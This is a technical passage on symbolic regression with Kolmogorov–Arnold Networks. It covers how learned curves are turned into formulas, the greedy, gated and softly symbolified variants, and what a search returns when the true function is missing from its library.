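$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2 + 0.74\,\mu_i^2 + 0.65\,\mu_i}$$

which does resemble the known formula. The resemblance owes a lot to the assumption, since it supplied the division and the products that the library lacked.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues looked for relations among all 18 quantities without choosing one to predict. They trained 200 networks, which fell into three groups. In one group, three curves looked like logarithms, which gave $\log V = \log\mu_r + \log\lambda$, or $V = \mu_r\lambda$, where $V$ is a volume associated with the knot. This relation is true by definition. The other two relations were also already known, and the team says it found nothing new.

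### Formulas for localized electrons

The physics problem concerns electrons in materials with an irregular structure. Some electron states spread through the whole material, while others stay in a small region. In certain models, an exact formula gives the boundary between the two kinds of state. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to classify states and then tried to recover the boundary.

In the simpler model, the boundary is $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$, where $E$ is the energy and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ describe the material. Alice, again the hypothetical user, notices that almost all the curves look straight or parabolic, so she restricts the library to linear and quadratic functions. The program returns a formula that classifies 99.0% of states correctly. Scaled so that $\lambda$ has the same coefficient as in the exact law, it is

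$$0.93\,\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2.41 + 0.16\,\alpha^2 + 0.07E^2 + 0.04\,\alpha + 0.03E = 0$$

Liu and colleagues suggest crossing out the small terms and rounding. Dropping the last four terms leaves $0.93\,\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2.41 = 0$. This equation has the right form, but its constant term is about 20% too large because the dropped terms had been compensating for it.

The second model is harder. Its boundary is $E + e^p = \lambda\cosh p$, where $p$ sets how quickly the coupling between sites falls off with distance. This formula classifies 98.6% of the states correctly. With a large library, the automatic mode returned a complicated formula containing sines, arctangents, a tanh and a Gaussian, with an accuracy of 97.1%. If Alice guesses that $p$ enters through cosh and makes the other curves linear or quadratic, she gets a shorter formula with an accuracy of about 97%. Using quadratics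 for $p$ as well lowers the accuracy to 95.4%.

None of these formulas is the exact law, although the library had both cosh and the exponential. They do illustrate the process, in which the user looks at the curves, guesses a smaller library, retrains and checks how much accuracy is lost. Liu and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over ordinary symbolic regression, where the user has to choose the operators before seeing anything. A recovered formula therefore partly reflects the user's guesses.

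### Multiplication nodes and compiled formulas

*KAN 2.0*, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, added tools that address some of these problems. The simplest is a node that multiplies two incoming sums. With such nodes, a KAN trained on $xy$ used one multiplication and straight lines, so naming the curves no longer required a square.

Another tool compiles a known formula into a KAN. It represents the formula as an expression tree, turns each function into an edge function, and fills the gaps between layers with curves that pass their input on unchanged. The researchers compiled all 120 equations in their Feynman collection this way. A user can then add curves to the compiled network and train it on data to correct the formula. The package also includes tests for whether a function splits into parts, similar to those in AI Feynman 2.0.

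The researchers tried the compiler on a law for elastic materials, which predicts the stress in a material from a 3 × 3 matrix $F$ that describes its deformation. They started from a linear law that holds for small deformations, and generated data from a more complicated one. For one entry of the stress, the compiled linear law had a loss of $10^{-2}$, and training reduced it only to $6 \times 10^{-3}$. The researchers then guessed that the determinant of $F$ mattered and supplied it as an extra input. The loss fell to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and after symbolic fitting and retraining it was $3 \times 10^{-11}$, with the formula

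$$0.42\,(F_{11}^2 + F_{12}^2 + F_{13}^2 - 1) + 0.28\log(\det F)$$

This is the correct law. Without the extra input, the network would have had to build the determinant, a sum of six triple products.

For another entry of the stress tensor, starting from the linear law gave a worse result than starting randomly. The final formula kept the linear terms, added small corrections and had a loss of $7 \times 10^{-3}$. A randomly initialized KAN led to the correct formula, $0.42\,(F_{11}F_{21} + F_{12}F_{22} + F_{13}F_{23})$, with a loss of $6 \times 10^{-9}$. The researchers suspect that the linear law lies near a poor solution from which training can't escape. They also caution that the exact recoveries aren't the main point, because their prior knowledge influenced the process.

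### Special functions and targets without a formula

Bessel functions can't be written as finite formulas using the functions on a scientific calculator. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on $\exp(J_0(20x) + y^2)$, where $J_0$ is a Bessel function, and one of its splines reproduced the rapid wiggles of $J_0(20x)$. They present this as an advantage over symbolic regression, which can't return the correct formula unless its library includes the Bessel function.

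In *Example 5* of the pykan tutorials, the learned spline is accurate, but no function in the default library matches it well. The best candidate is a Gaussian with an $R^2$ of 0.71, followed by $1/x^2$ at 0.21. An attentive user could infer from these low scores that the library lacks the right function, but the automatic mode would have inserted the Gaussian anyway, since it always takes the top candidate. The tutorial then adds the Bessel function to the library, but the default settings still don't find a good match, because the sweep for $b$ stops at 10 and the target needs 20.

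Liu and colleagues also fitted 15 special functions of two variables without knowing whether exact KANs existed for them. Small KANs approximated the functions well. For the Bessel function with its order as a second variable, the best KAN had a test error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0055 for the best standard network. In such cases, the user gets curves to plot or tabulate but no formula.

A KAN's flexibility is a disadvantage when a simple formula exists. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues report that KANs came second to last on GEOBENCH, a symbolic regression benchmark, and attribute this to the network's capacity to fit functions that have no symbolic form. Standard training does not push a curve toward a library function. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a KAN that chooses symbolic terms during training and keeps splines where those terms don't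 suffice.

As *KAN 2.0* acknowledges, a KAN's size can also make it hard to interpret, even if each curve is easy to interpret, because the reader still has to work out what hundreds of curves compute together.

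## Choosing operators by their effect on the whole network

Auto-symbolic fitting compares each curve of a KAN with a list of functions and replaces the curve with the best match, without checking how this changes the network's output. Newer methods either add that check or choose the functions while the network trains.

### Why naming one curve at a time fails

Several functions often fit a curve almost equally well, so small differences in fitting or training can decide which one is chosen. The constants $b$ and $c$ in $a\,f(bx+c)+d$ are hard to fit, and a program may find good values for one function and poor ones for another. The curve also changes a little with the random initial weights. Francesco Sovrano and colleagues measured the effect in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They trained KANs on the formula for kinetic energy, $m(u^2+v^2+w^2)/2$,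 with three random seeds and otherwise identical settings. After auto-symbolic fitting, the squared error averaged 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210, so one of the three runs must account for nearly all the error.

Errors also grow or shrink as they pass through the network. Suppose one curve's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 5, and a named function matches the curve to within 0.1 everywhere, so its $R^2$ is at least 0.995. If the next curve is an exponential, an error of 0.1 changes the result by about 10%, which is 16 units at the top of the range. If the next curve is nearly flat, the same error hardly matters, even though the first curve's $R^2$ is the same in both cases. After a bad replacement, the remaining curves have to compensate, which can pull them away from their correct shapes.

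A deeper problem is that an accurate network may not contain the expected functions at all. James Bagrow and Josh Bongard show this in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* with the function $\sin(x)/x$ on the range from 1 to 15. Their network has two curves, both functions of $x$, and one node that multiplies them. The obvious solution is a sine and a reciprocal. But for any function $h$ that is never zero,

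$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = \big[h(x)\sin x\big]\cdot\Big[\frac{1}{x\,h(x)}\Big]$$

The training data only constrain the product, so every choice of $h$ fits them equally well. The standard KAN fitted the data well with two curves that match no simple function, which gives it a symbolic fidelity of 0%. In five runs with different seeds, the best fit of a scaled and shifted sine or reciprocal to any curve had an $R^2$ of only 0.89, although every network had a squared test error of about a millionth or less. Better curve fitting can't recover the sine and the reciprocal, because the networks didn't learn them.

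Consecutive layers allow the same kind of freedom. A network can compute $\sin(x^2)$ with a square followed by a sine, or with $x^4$ followed by $\sin\sqrt{u}$. Both versions are equally accurate, but few libraries would include $\sin\sqrt{u}$ as an operator.

### Trying each operator in place

Sovrano and colleagues keep the trained KAN and its library but judge each operator by the error of the whole network. Their greedy method has five steps:

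1. Rank the remaining spline curves by importance and take the top one.
2. Replace it with an operator from the library, with adjustable scale and shift.
3. Retrain the whole network briefly and record its loss on validation data.
4. Restore the network and repeat for every other operator.
5. Keep the operator with the lowest loss and go on to the next curve.

With $M$ curves, $K$ operators and $\tau$ training steps per trial, the conversion takes about $MK\tau$ steps. The experiments used 25 operators and 100 steps per trial, so each curve takes 2,500 steps. At the standard settings, all the training before the conversion takes 1,000 steps. The method never revisits a choice, so a mistake on an early curve stays in the formula.

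The researchers chose ten of the Feynman equations and sampled up to 2,000 training points for each. They varied one setting at a time: the number of addition nodes (5 to 100), the strength of the penalty on active curves (0.0001 to 0.1), and the number of pruning rounds (one to five). The table compares the median test error across these settings for two ways of converting the same kind of spline network, one curve at a time and by the greedy method.

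| Equation | One at a time | Greedy | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity between two bodies | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | −99.8% |
| Friction | 9.49 | 0.0331 | −99.7% |
| Kinetic energy | 69.4 | 0.643 | −99.1% |
| Potential of a moving charge | 0.00113 | 0.0000325 | −97% |
| Relativistic mass | 0.0736 | 0.00238 | −97% |
| Doppler shift | 0.0188 | 0.00272 | −86% |
| Field of a point charge | 0.000381 | 0.000141 | −63% |
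| Dipole field, from coordinates | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | −8% |
| Dipole field, from an angle | 0.000222 | 0.000216 | −3% |
| Magnetic moment | 0.000217 | 0.000672 | +210% |

The median improvement is about 91%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 99.8%, comes from the friction formula, where the greedy method combined with bell-shaped curves instead of splines cut the error to 0.0212. On three of the ten equations, including the magnetic moment, bell-shaped curves with ordinary one-at-a-time fitting gave the best results. The network's choice of curve representation can therefore matter as much as the method that chooses operators for those curves.

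The largest percentages partly reflect how badly the old method did. The friction formula is just $\mu N$, and these networks had multiplication nodes. With both variables spread evenly between 1 and 5, their product has a variance of about 26. The old method's error of 9.49 is more than a third of that, which is very poor for such a simple target.

These figures measure prediction error, not how often a method found the correct formula, and even a wrong operator can give a low error after retraining. The greedy method also gets far more training than its rival, which may account for some of the gain. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the computing budgets.

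Every method in the comparison used a simplicity weight of zero, which removed the penalty on complicated functions, so that hand-assigned complexity values couldn't settle near-ties. Those values also depend on how a function is written. For example, a sine and a suitably shifted cosine are the same curve but could carry different penalties. Without the penalty, the comparison shows more clearly the effect of evaluating operators inside the network instead of on isolated curves.

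### Learning the choice during training

The gated version of the method saves most of the trials. It starts without splines and makes each curve a blend of all 25 operators:

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{25} \pi_k\big(\alpha_k\, g_k(\beta_k x + \gamma_k) + \delta_k\big)$$

Here $g_k$ is an operator, and the weights $\pi_k$ are positive and sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights together with the scales and shifts, while a penalty on evenly spread weights pushes each curve toward a single operator. The program gradually drops the weakest operators until each curve has five left. It then picks the one with the largest weight and runs a short greedy check among the five, which takes 500 steps per curve instead of 2,500.

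The gated version had mixed results. At the standard settings, it had no successful run on two of the ten equations, gravity and kinetic energy. It beat one-at-a-time fitting on three of the six equations that have results across the sweep. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning removed good operators before the weights had settled, in which case a slower schedule might help.

Bagrow and Bongard also put the library inside the network, but they keep the spline as one of the options. In a softly symbolified KAN, or S2KAN, each curve is a sum of terms with a gate on every term:

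$$\phi(x) = \sum_{s} z_s c_s \psi_s(x) + \sum_{f} z_f c_f \psi_f(x) + z_r\,\phi_{\text{spline}}(x)$$

The first sum contains named functions such as $x^2$ or a logarithm. The second contains structured bases, which are families like $\sin x, \cos x, \sin 2x, \cos 2x$ or a series of polynomials. The last term is an ordinary KAN curve. Each gate $z$ is 1 if its term is in use and 0 if not, and each $c$ is a trainable coefficient. A curve can therefore be a sum of several named functions, whereas auto-symbolic fitting allows only one. But these functions have no adjustable scale or shift inside them, so an earlier layer has to rescale the input to produce a sine with an unusual frequency.

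Gradient-based training can't adjust a gate that is strictly open or closed, so each gate has a trainable probability $p$ of being open. During training, the program draws a random value between 0 and 1 for each gate, with a nonzero probability of drawing exactly 0 or exactly 1. After training, it keeps the terms whose gates have $p$ above one half.

The loss balances accuracy against the number of terms:

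$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\log(\text{MSE} + 10^{-12}) + \beta\,\frac{\log n}{2n}\sum_m w_m p_m$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $n$ is the number of training points, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $w_m$ is 1 for a named function or a basis term and 15 for a spline, which has 15 adjustable numbers. With 800 training points and $\beta = 1$, an extra named function offsets its penalty if it lowers the squared error by about 0.8%, while a spline has to lower it by about 12%. The penalty is off for the first few hundred rounds of training so that useful terms can develop before gates start to close.

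On $\sin(x)/x$, with a dictionary of $x$, $1/x$ and four sines and cosines, the S2KAN learned a sine and a reciprocal and reached a symbolic fidelity of 100%. This example shows how the method resolves the ambiguity, but it isn't a hard test of the search because the dictionary was tiny and contained both functions.

### What symbolic fidelity measures

Symbolic fidelity is the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match. To make this precise, Bagrow and Bongard first specify a symbolic language, which consists of

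- a list of functions, each of which may be scaled and shifted;
- a budget $J$, the largest number of functions from the list that one formula may use;
- a tolerance $\epsilon$.

A formula in this language combines the functions by addition, multiplication or nesting. A curve $\phi_e$ is expressible if some allowed formula $s$ satisfies

$$\text{RMS}(\phi_e - s) \le \epsilon\cdot\text{SD}(\phi_e)$$

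where the root mean square and the standard deviation cover the inputs that actually reach that curve. This is the same as requiring an $R^2$ of at least $1-\epsilon^2$, which is 0.9999 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 0.99 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. A curve is active if its variance exceeds 1% of the variance of the sum it feeds into, and is not negligible compared with the variance of the network's output. Then

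$$\text{symbolic fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of active curves that are expressible}}{\text{number of active curves}}$$

The program that estimates this number tries only sums of up to $J$ functions, so it can miss curves that a product or a nested formula would match.

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing the function list, the number of functions allowed per curve and the value of $\epsilon$. Standard KANs trained on power plant data had a median fidelity of 0% with one function per curve and $\epsilon = 0.01$, but the same networks scored 74.5% with three functions and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Most experiments used a list of $x$, $x^2$ and sine. These functions were also available to the S2KANs during training, and Bagrow and Bongard note that such an overlap can favor their method. The fitted sums can also contain large terms that nearly cancel. Limiting the size of each term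 left 95% of the scores unchanged, but one median fell from 64% to 46%.

A network can score high and still be inaccurate or have an unreadable formula. When small S2KANs failed to learn $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$, they closed every gate and returned a constant. They scored 100% by convention because they had no active curves left. S2KANs trained on the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics, reached 100% at the looser tolerance with 40 curves in four layers. Each curve had a short formula, but the whole expression would be unreadable if multiplied out.

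### How softly symbolified networks perform

The table gives median results for four sets of measurements. Symbolic fidelity is measured with one function per curve and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the strictest setting.

| Data | Test $R^2$, KAN | Test $R^2$, S2KAN | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, S2KAN | Fidelity, KAN | Fidelity, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a wing section | 0.911 | 0.912 | 450 | 104 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
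| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 6,720 | 76 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 375 | 37 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 450 | 61 | 0% | 19.4% |

S2KANs are much smaller than standard KANs and about as accurate. Two controls suggest that the named functions account for their higher fidelity. Training the standard KAN with the logarithm of the error hardly changed its scores. Gating only the splines, with no named functions or structured bases available, gave a fidelity between 0% and 6.5% at the same setting, so removing curves is not enough to make the remaining ones nameable. Bagrow and Bongard also found limits to removal in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), where gates on whole curves gave small, accurate networks only when combined with methods for learning how many layers to use.

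Some of the learned responses also became more plausible. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but standard KANs predicted a strength loss of more than 1 megapascal for 63.5% of the recipes tested, compared with 8.8% for S2KANs. In one S2KAN, the curve most responsible for the predicted effect of age was a straight line plus two sine and cosine terms. Over the range of inputs in use, these terms add up to a curve that rises and flattens. The functions in a formula needn't reflect a physical mechanism, so the sine and cosine terms don't imply that concrete strength oscillates.

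The penalty can also remove behavior that the network needs to reproduce. On a chaotic three-species food-chain model, an S2KAN with $\beta = 1$ cut the parameters from 405 to about 88 and had higher fidelity than the standard KAN, but its one-step error was five times as large, and the typical network was no longer chaotic when run on its own predictions. Reducing the penalty to a tenth of that strength avoided most of this damage, though results varied widely between runs.

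On ten benchmark formulas with three network shapes each, the S2KANs' median fidelity was never below the standard KANs'. Their accuracy was worse, however. The standard KAN met a strict accuracy threshold in 29 of the 30 cases and the S2KAN in 23. In some of the failures, the dictionary lacked a function in the target. But it had everything needed for $\sin(x^2)\cos(x) - 1$, which equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin(x^2+x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(x^2-x) - 1$$

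A network with one hidden layer can represent this formula exactly with seven open gates. The typical S2KAN of that shape kept the equivalent of 58 parameters and reached an $R^2$ of only 0.95, and adding a multiplication node lowered the $R^2$ to 0.80. Training usually didn't find the exact representation, much as Gupta and LaGrow found with trees built from a single operator.

### One function per unit, one layer, or no library

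*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) moves the functions from the connections to the nodes. Each node forms several weighted sums of its inputs, typically three, and applies a blend of library functions to each sum. Gradually lowering a "temperature" setting during training sharpens the blends. The program then keeps one function and one weighted sum per node, can remove nodes that contribute little, and refines the remaining constants. Martius and Lampert's equation learner also applied fixed functions to weighted sums, but the researchers assigned a function to each node in advance.

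For the target $x^2$, the network kept one linear unit followed by one square. For

$$\frac{\sin 3x}{1+x^2} + 0.4\cos 5x$$

it had a relative error of 0.8% and kept six units: a square, three sines, a cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$. All these functions appear in the target, but the network composes them in layers and adds the results, so its formula has a different structure.

The larger experiments are harder to count as discoveries. To model the Van der Pol oscillator, Faroughi and colleagues supplied the form of the equations and trained the network to represent the motion while estimating three constants. The library offered only sine, cosine, exponential, $x$ and $x^2$. Almost all of the 24 units became sines, cosines or $x$, which is unsurprising for an oscillation, and a longer stretch of the same motion led to a different arrangement. In another experiment, the solution was $\sin^3(6x)$,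 which equals $\frac{3}{4}\sin 6x - \frac{1}{4}\sin 18x$, so it needs only two sine units. The network again used 24, and on the shorter range these included functions such as exponentials and squares.

The network was still accurate on the wider range in that experiment, with a relative error of 0.9%, compared with 21% for a KAN built from polynomials and 22% for a standard network. In *Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics*, Slote and Fish (2026) tested Symbolic-KAN on the sine-Gordon equation, a wave equation with a sine term. Symbolic-KAN fitted the data with an $R^2$ between 0.92 and 0.99 but didn't isolate any of the equation's terms.

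Their own method removes most of the ambiguity by using a single layer to represent the equation. With $u$ for the height of the wave, the damped version of the equation is

$$u_{tt} = c^2u_{xx} - \sin u - \gamma u_t$$

where the subscripts mark rates of change in time and space. One curve takes $u$, another $u_{xx}$ and a third $u_t$, and the network adds the results. No later layer can undo a distortion and no multiplication node can trade factors, so if the three inputs vary independently, the data determine each curve up to a constant. The curve for $u$ came out as $-\sin u$ over about two full cycles, without any list of functions. The drawback is that such a network can't represent a product like $u\,u_x$ unless the user supplies it as an input.

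Two other methods use the library at different stages. *PH-Symb* (2026), which models physical systems through their energy, fits a sparse sum of candidate functions to each spline during training, because replacing the spline afterwards may alter the model. Gao and colleagues use a library only after training. The units of their MorphingNet have parameters that can gradually turn an exponential into a damped oscillation or a power law, so the trained network is already a formula, though usually a long one. The program then uses a library to shorten the formula, accepting a rewrite only if the whole formula's error stays within a set limit. This recovered the original formula for 96 of 104 targets whose functions were all in the library.

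### Computing time and accuracy

The greedy method's extra computation comes after training and grows with the size of both the network and the library. A network for the friction formula with five addition nodes and two multiplication nodes has 25 curves before pruning. Converting all of them would take 62,500 steps, and doubling the library would double that number.

Methods with gates or blends add work throughout training, because every step evaluates every function in the library. With the dictionaries of 10 to 12 terms that Bagrow and Bongard used on real data, training took about 1.6 times as long as for a standard KAN. On the wing data, it took 4.3 minutes instead of 2.8 on a single processor core. Some of that time is recovered when the finished network runs, because closed terms are removed. S2KANs processed batches of 256 inputs between 1.5 and 30 times as fast as standard KANs.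 In Symbolic-KAN, each candidate sum needs its own blend, so a unit with three sums and a library of five functions evaluates 15 functions at every step until the choices are final.

The published accuracy figures can't be used to rank the three methods, since Sovrano and colleagues compared ways of converting a KAN, Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KANs with unconverted splines, and Faroughi and colleagues compared their network with other equation solvers. The greedy method is the natural choice for a KAN that has already been trained, because the other two require training a new network. But it can only replace curves that resemble a function in the library. If the KAN has split $\sin(x)/x$ badly, brief retraining may not be enough to turn the resulting curves into a sine and a reciprocal. Training with the library functions in place can prevent such a split, but it produces a different network,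 whose formula doesn't explain the original one.

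## What comes back when the true function is missing from the library

Every method described so far builds its formulas from a supplied set of functions. When the target requires a function outside that set, such as a square root or a logarithm, the search still returns formulas without warning, and some of them may fit the data very well.

### Three possible outcomes

What comes back depends on the other operators in the library, the range of the recorded inputs and the size limit.

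Sometimes the search can rebuild the missing function exactly from other operators. With an exponential and a logarithm but no square root, it can write $\sqrt{x}$ as $e^{0.5\ln x}$, which takes five nodes instead of two. This formula is harder to recognize, but it is correct for every positive $x$. However, if the exponential and the logarithm each have a complexity of 3, the exact formula has a complexity of 9, and a shorter approximation may come before it on the Pareto front. If the exact formula exceeds the size limit, the search can't represent it.

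If the library contains only arithmetic operators, the search can only approximate $\sqrt{x}$. Every arithmetic formula in $x$ is a ratio of two polynomials, $P(x)/Q(x)$. If such a ratio equaled $\sqrt{x}$, squaring both sides would give $x\,Q(x)^2 = P(x)^2$, which is impossible because the left side has odd degree and the right side has even degree. But a ratio of polynomials can approximate $\sqrt{x}$ closely over the range of the recorded inputs, and the search will return one that does.

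A good approximation may also exist but be too long for the search's size limit. Suppose the target is a sine over ten full cycles and the library has only addition and multiplication, so every formula is a polynomial. The sine has ten peaks and ten troughs, and a polynomial that turns 20 times has a degree of at least 21. Its tree needs at least 21 copies of $x$ and 20 multiplications, or 41 nodes before any additions or constants, while PySR's default limit is 30. The search would return something crude with a high loss, probably close to a flat line. Something similar may have happened in the three-body experiment, where the search stalled at an $R^2$ of about 0.4 when it had the distances but not the angles.

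Of these outcomes, a close approximation is the most likely to be mistaken for the true law, and a crude formula is the least likely.

### Why polynomials can fit almost anything

Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as one likes. If $f$ is continuous on the interval from $a$ to $b$, endpoints included, then for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a polynomial $p$ with

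$$|f(x) - p(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ from } a \text{ to } b$$

Addition, multiplication and fitted constants are enough to write any polynomial. A library with only those two operators can therefore closely match any continuous law in one or more variables over the recorded range, if the size limit allows it. So a low loss is not evidence that the library contained the right functions.

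The theorem doesn't limit how many terms the polynomial needs. Smooth functions over short ranges need few, but functions with kinks need many. To stay within 0.01 of $|x|$ between −1 and 1, a polynomial needs a degree of about 28. As Gao and colleagues point out, the error of the best ratio of polynomials for $|x|$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$ as the degree $n$ grows, much faster than that of the best polynomial. Since a ReLU unit computes $(x + |x|)/2$, the same applies to the kinks in many networks. Adding division to a library makes it more useful, but it also makes a missing function easier to overlook.

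Nor does the theorem say anything about inputs outside the interval. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a small construction. Take any function $f$ on an interval with midpoint $m$ and half-width $r$, and add a term to it:

$$f(x) + \varepsilon\Big(\frac{x-m}{r}\Big)^N$$

The new function stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ inside the interval, but the extra term grows like the $N$th power of $x$ outside it. For $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$ on the interval from 0.5 to 2, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 4$, $f$ equals 10 at $x = 100$, while the new function equals about 3 million.

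Even perfect measurements at finitely many points wouldn't determine the function. If $f$ fits the data exactly at $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so does $f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)\cdots(x-x_n)$ for every value of $c$. Choosing between these functions requires a preference for short formulas or knowledge from outside the data, and how short a formula is depends on which operators are in the library.

### A missing square root

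Take the target $\sqrt{x}$, inputs from 0.5 to 2, and a library with only arithmetic. One formula within easy reach is

$$\frac{1+3x}{3+x}$$

which also equals $3 - 8/(x+3)$ and so takes only seven nodes. Its error has a simple form:

$$\frac{1+3x}{3+x} - \sqrt{x} = \frac{(1-\sqrt{x})^3}{3+x}$$

Near $x = 1$, $1-\sqrt{x}$ is small and its cube is tiny, so the formula matches the square root's value, slope and curvature at that point. From $x = 0.5$ to $x = 2$, the error is at most about 1%, and the $R^2$ is about 0.999. A search that tuned the three constants could do slightly better.

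| $x$ | $\sqrt{x}$ | $(1+3x)/(3+x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.400 |
| 10 | 3.162 | 2.385 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.922 |

Besides making bad predictions at 10 and 100, the formula can mislead a reader about the physics. Suppose $x$ is the height from which someone drops an object in a vacuum, and the output is its speed on impact, in units that make the speed exactly $\sqrt{x}$. The formula levels off and never exceeds 3, which a reader would take for a terminal velocity, wrongly concluding that air resistance limits the fall. The formula also gives an object dropped from height zero a speed of 1/3, which might look like an initial push.

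In biology, the same formula would suggest a different story. It can be written as

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{8}{3}\cdot\frac{x}{3+x}$$

which is a constant background plus the standard curve for an enzyme that becomes saturated. The 3 in the denominator would be the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its maximum rate. A researcher could look up that value, compare it with other enzymes and publish it. But the three constants come from matching a square root near $x = 1$, and a different range of inputs would have given different ones.

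The true law also follows a scaling rule that the substitute lacks. Quadrupling $x$ doubles $\sqrt{x}$ whatever the starting value, and physicists often identify a mechanism from such a rule.

In symbolic distillation, the network's errors make it harder to notice that an approximation has replaced the true function. If the component being distilled is accurate only to 1%, an approximation with a 1% error may fit its outputs as well as the true law does.

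### Pipe friction and a Bessel function

Gao and colleagues mention two published cases. One concerns the Colebrook equation, which engineers use to calculate friction in pipes:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = -2\log_{10}\Big(\frac{2.51}{\text{Re}\sqrt{\lambda}} + \frac{k}{3.71}\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the friction factor, $k$ is the roughness of the pipe wall relative to the pipe's diameter, and Re is the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the flow and falls with the fluid's viscosity. The friction factor appears on both sides. Solving for it requires the Lambert W function, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)} = z$, which no finite formula made of calculator functions can equal. For a perfectly smooth pipe, the solution is

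$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = 0.869\,W(0.459\,\text{Re})$$

In 2018, Pavel Praks and Dejan Brkić ran an evolutionary search on this problem without W in the library. According to Gao and colleagues, it returned logarithmic approximations. There is a good mathematical reason for that. For large $z$,

$$W(z) \approx \ln z - \ln\ln z + \frac{\ln\ln z}{\ln z}$$

For a smooth pipe at a Reynolds number of 100,000, the first two terms give a value of W that is 2.6% too low, and using all three reduces the error to 0.03%. An engineer who needs a quick way to calculate friction loses almost no accuracy. Someone who reads the approximation as physics could mistake its several logarithms for separate effects, although the original equation has only one logarithm.

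Whether a function is missing can also depend on which variable the formula is for. If we write $X$ for $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ and solve the Colebrook equation for the Reynolds number, we get

$$\text{Re} = \frac{2.51\,X}{10^{-X/2} - k/3.71}$$

The formula for flow in terms of friction is exact and needs only a square root, a power and arithmetic, so the same library can express it, even though it can't express friction in terms of flow.

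The other case comes from a transformer that Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues described in 2022, which had learned to write formulas for sequences of numbers. When asked for a Bessel function, it returned the function's asymptotic form, an approximation that improves as the input grows. For the Bessel function $J_0$, the asymptotic form is

$$J_0(x) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi x}}\,\cos\Big(x - \frac{\pi}{4}\Big)$$

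It is off by 0.3% at $x = 10$ and by 2% at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.1$ it gives 1.95 instead of the true 0.998, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero.

Unlike the substitute for the square root, this one works for arbitrarily large inputs and breaks down near zero. It correctly shows the waves of $J_0$ shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{x}$ far from the origin. But $J_0$ can describe the shape of a vibrating circular drum with its center at $x = 0$, where the formula wrongly predicts an infinitely high peak.

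### Removing functions on purpose

Yao and colleagues measured how much accuracy is usually lost when a function is missing from the library, which can't be judged from individual cases. On their 129 synthetic problems, they replaced the full list of terms with a shorter list of polynomials only: the first four powers of each variable and some products of two variables.

There are three tests besides the earlier 1% test. The first is the same test with a limit of 0.1%. The second requires a squared error below a hundred-millionth of the variance, both inside and outside the range of the training data. The third, symbolic accuracy, requires a language model to answer yes all ten times it is asked whether some choice of constants would make the formula equal to the true one.

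| Test | Full list | Polynomials only | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 77.7% | 27.5% | 35% |
| Within 0.1% | 62.6% | 8.9% | 14% |
| Near-exact, inside and outside the range | 39.5% | 4.7% | 12% |
| Symbolic accuracy | 19.8% | 1.6% | 8% |

Missing functions seem to do the least damage on the most lenient test, which is a fit to within 1%. Polynomials passed it on about 35 of the 129 problems (27%), but had the right form for only two. Adding the language model's terms to the polynomial list raised the pass rate to 58.1%, which supports the view that missing functions had caused many of the failures.

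Even with the full list, far more formulas were accurate than correct. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because a formula counted as a failure if even one of its ten judgments was negative. The full list also uses guarded functions such as $\log(|v|+a)$, which the judge may not have accepted as equal to an ordinary logarithm.

A smaller gap in the library is harder to see. Yao and colleagues also tried a library without cosines or adjustable powers. Its sine terms had an adjustable frequency but no shift, so they couldn't reproduce a cosine. Success at the 1% level fell only from 77.7% to 70.0%, but success on the near-exact test fell from 39.5% to 23.6%. The missing terms would seem to hardly matter if only the 1% figure were reported.

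Removing terms from a library also makes it smaller, which itself changes the search. To separate the two effects, the researchers picked 15 problems that each needed exactly one family of functions (exponential, trigonometric, logarithmic or fractional power). They removed either that family or an equal number of terms that the problem didn't need.

This comparison was inconclusive at the 1% level. The search solved 53.3% of the problems when the library lacked the needed terms and 63.3% when it lacked the irrelevant ones, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 21.7 percentage points. The difference was clear on the near-exact test, where the search solved 1.7% and 21.7% of the problems, respectively, with an interval of 6.7 to 36.7 points.

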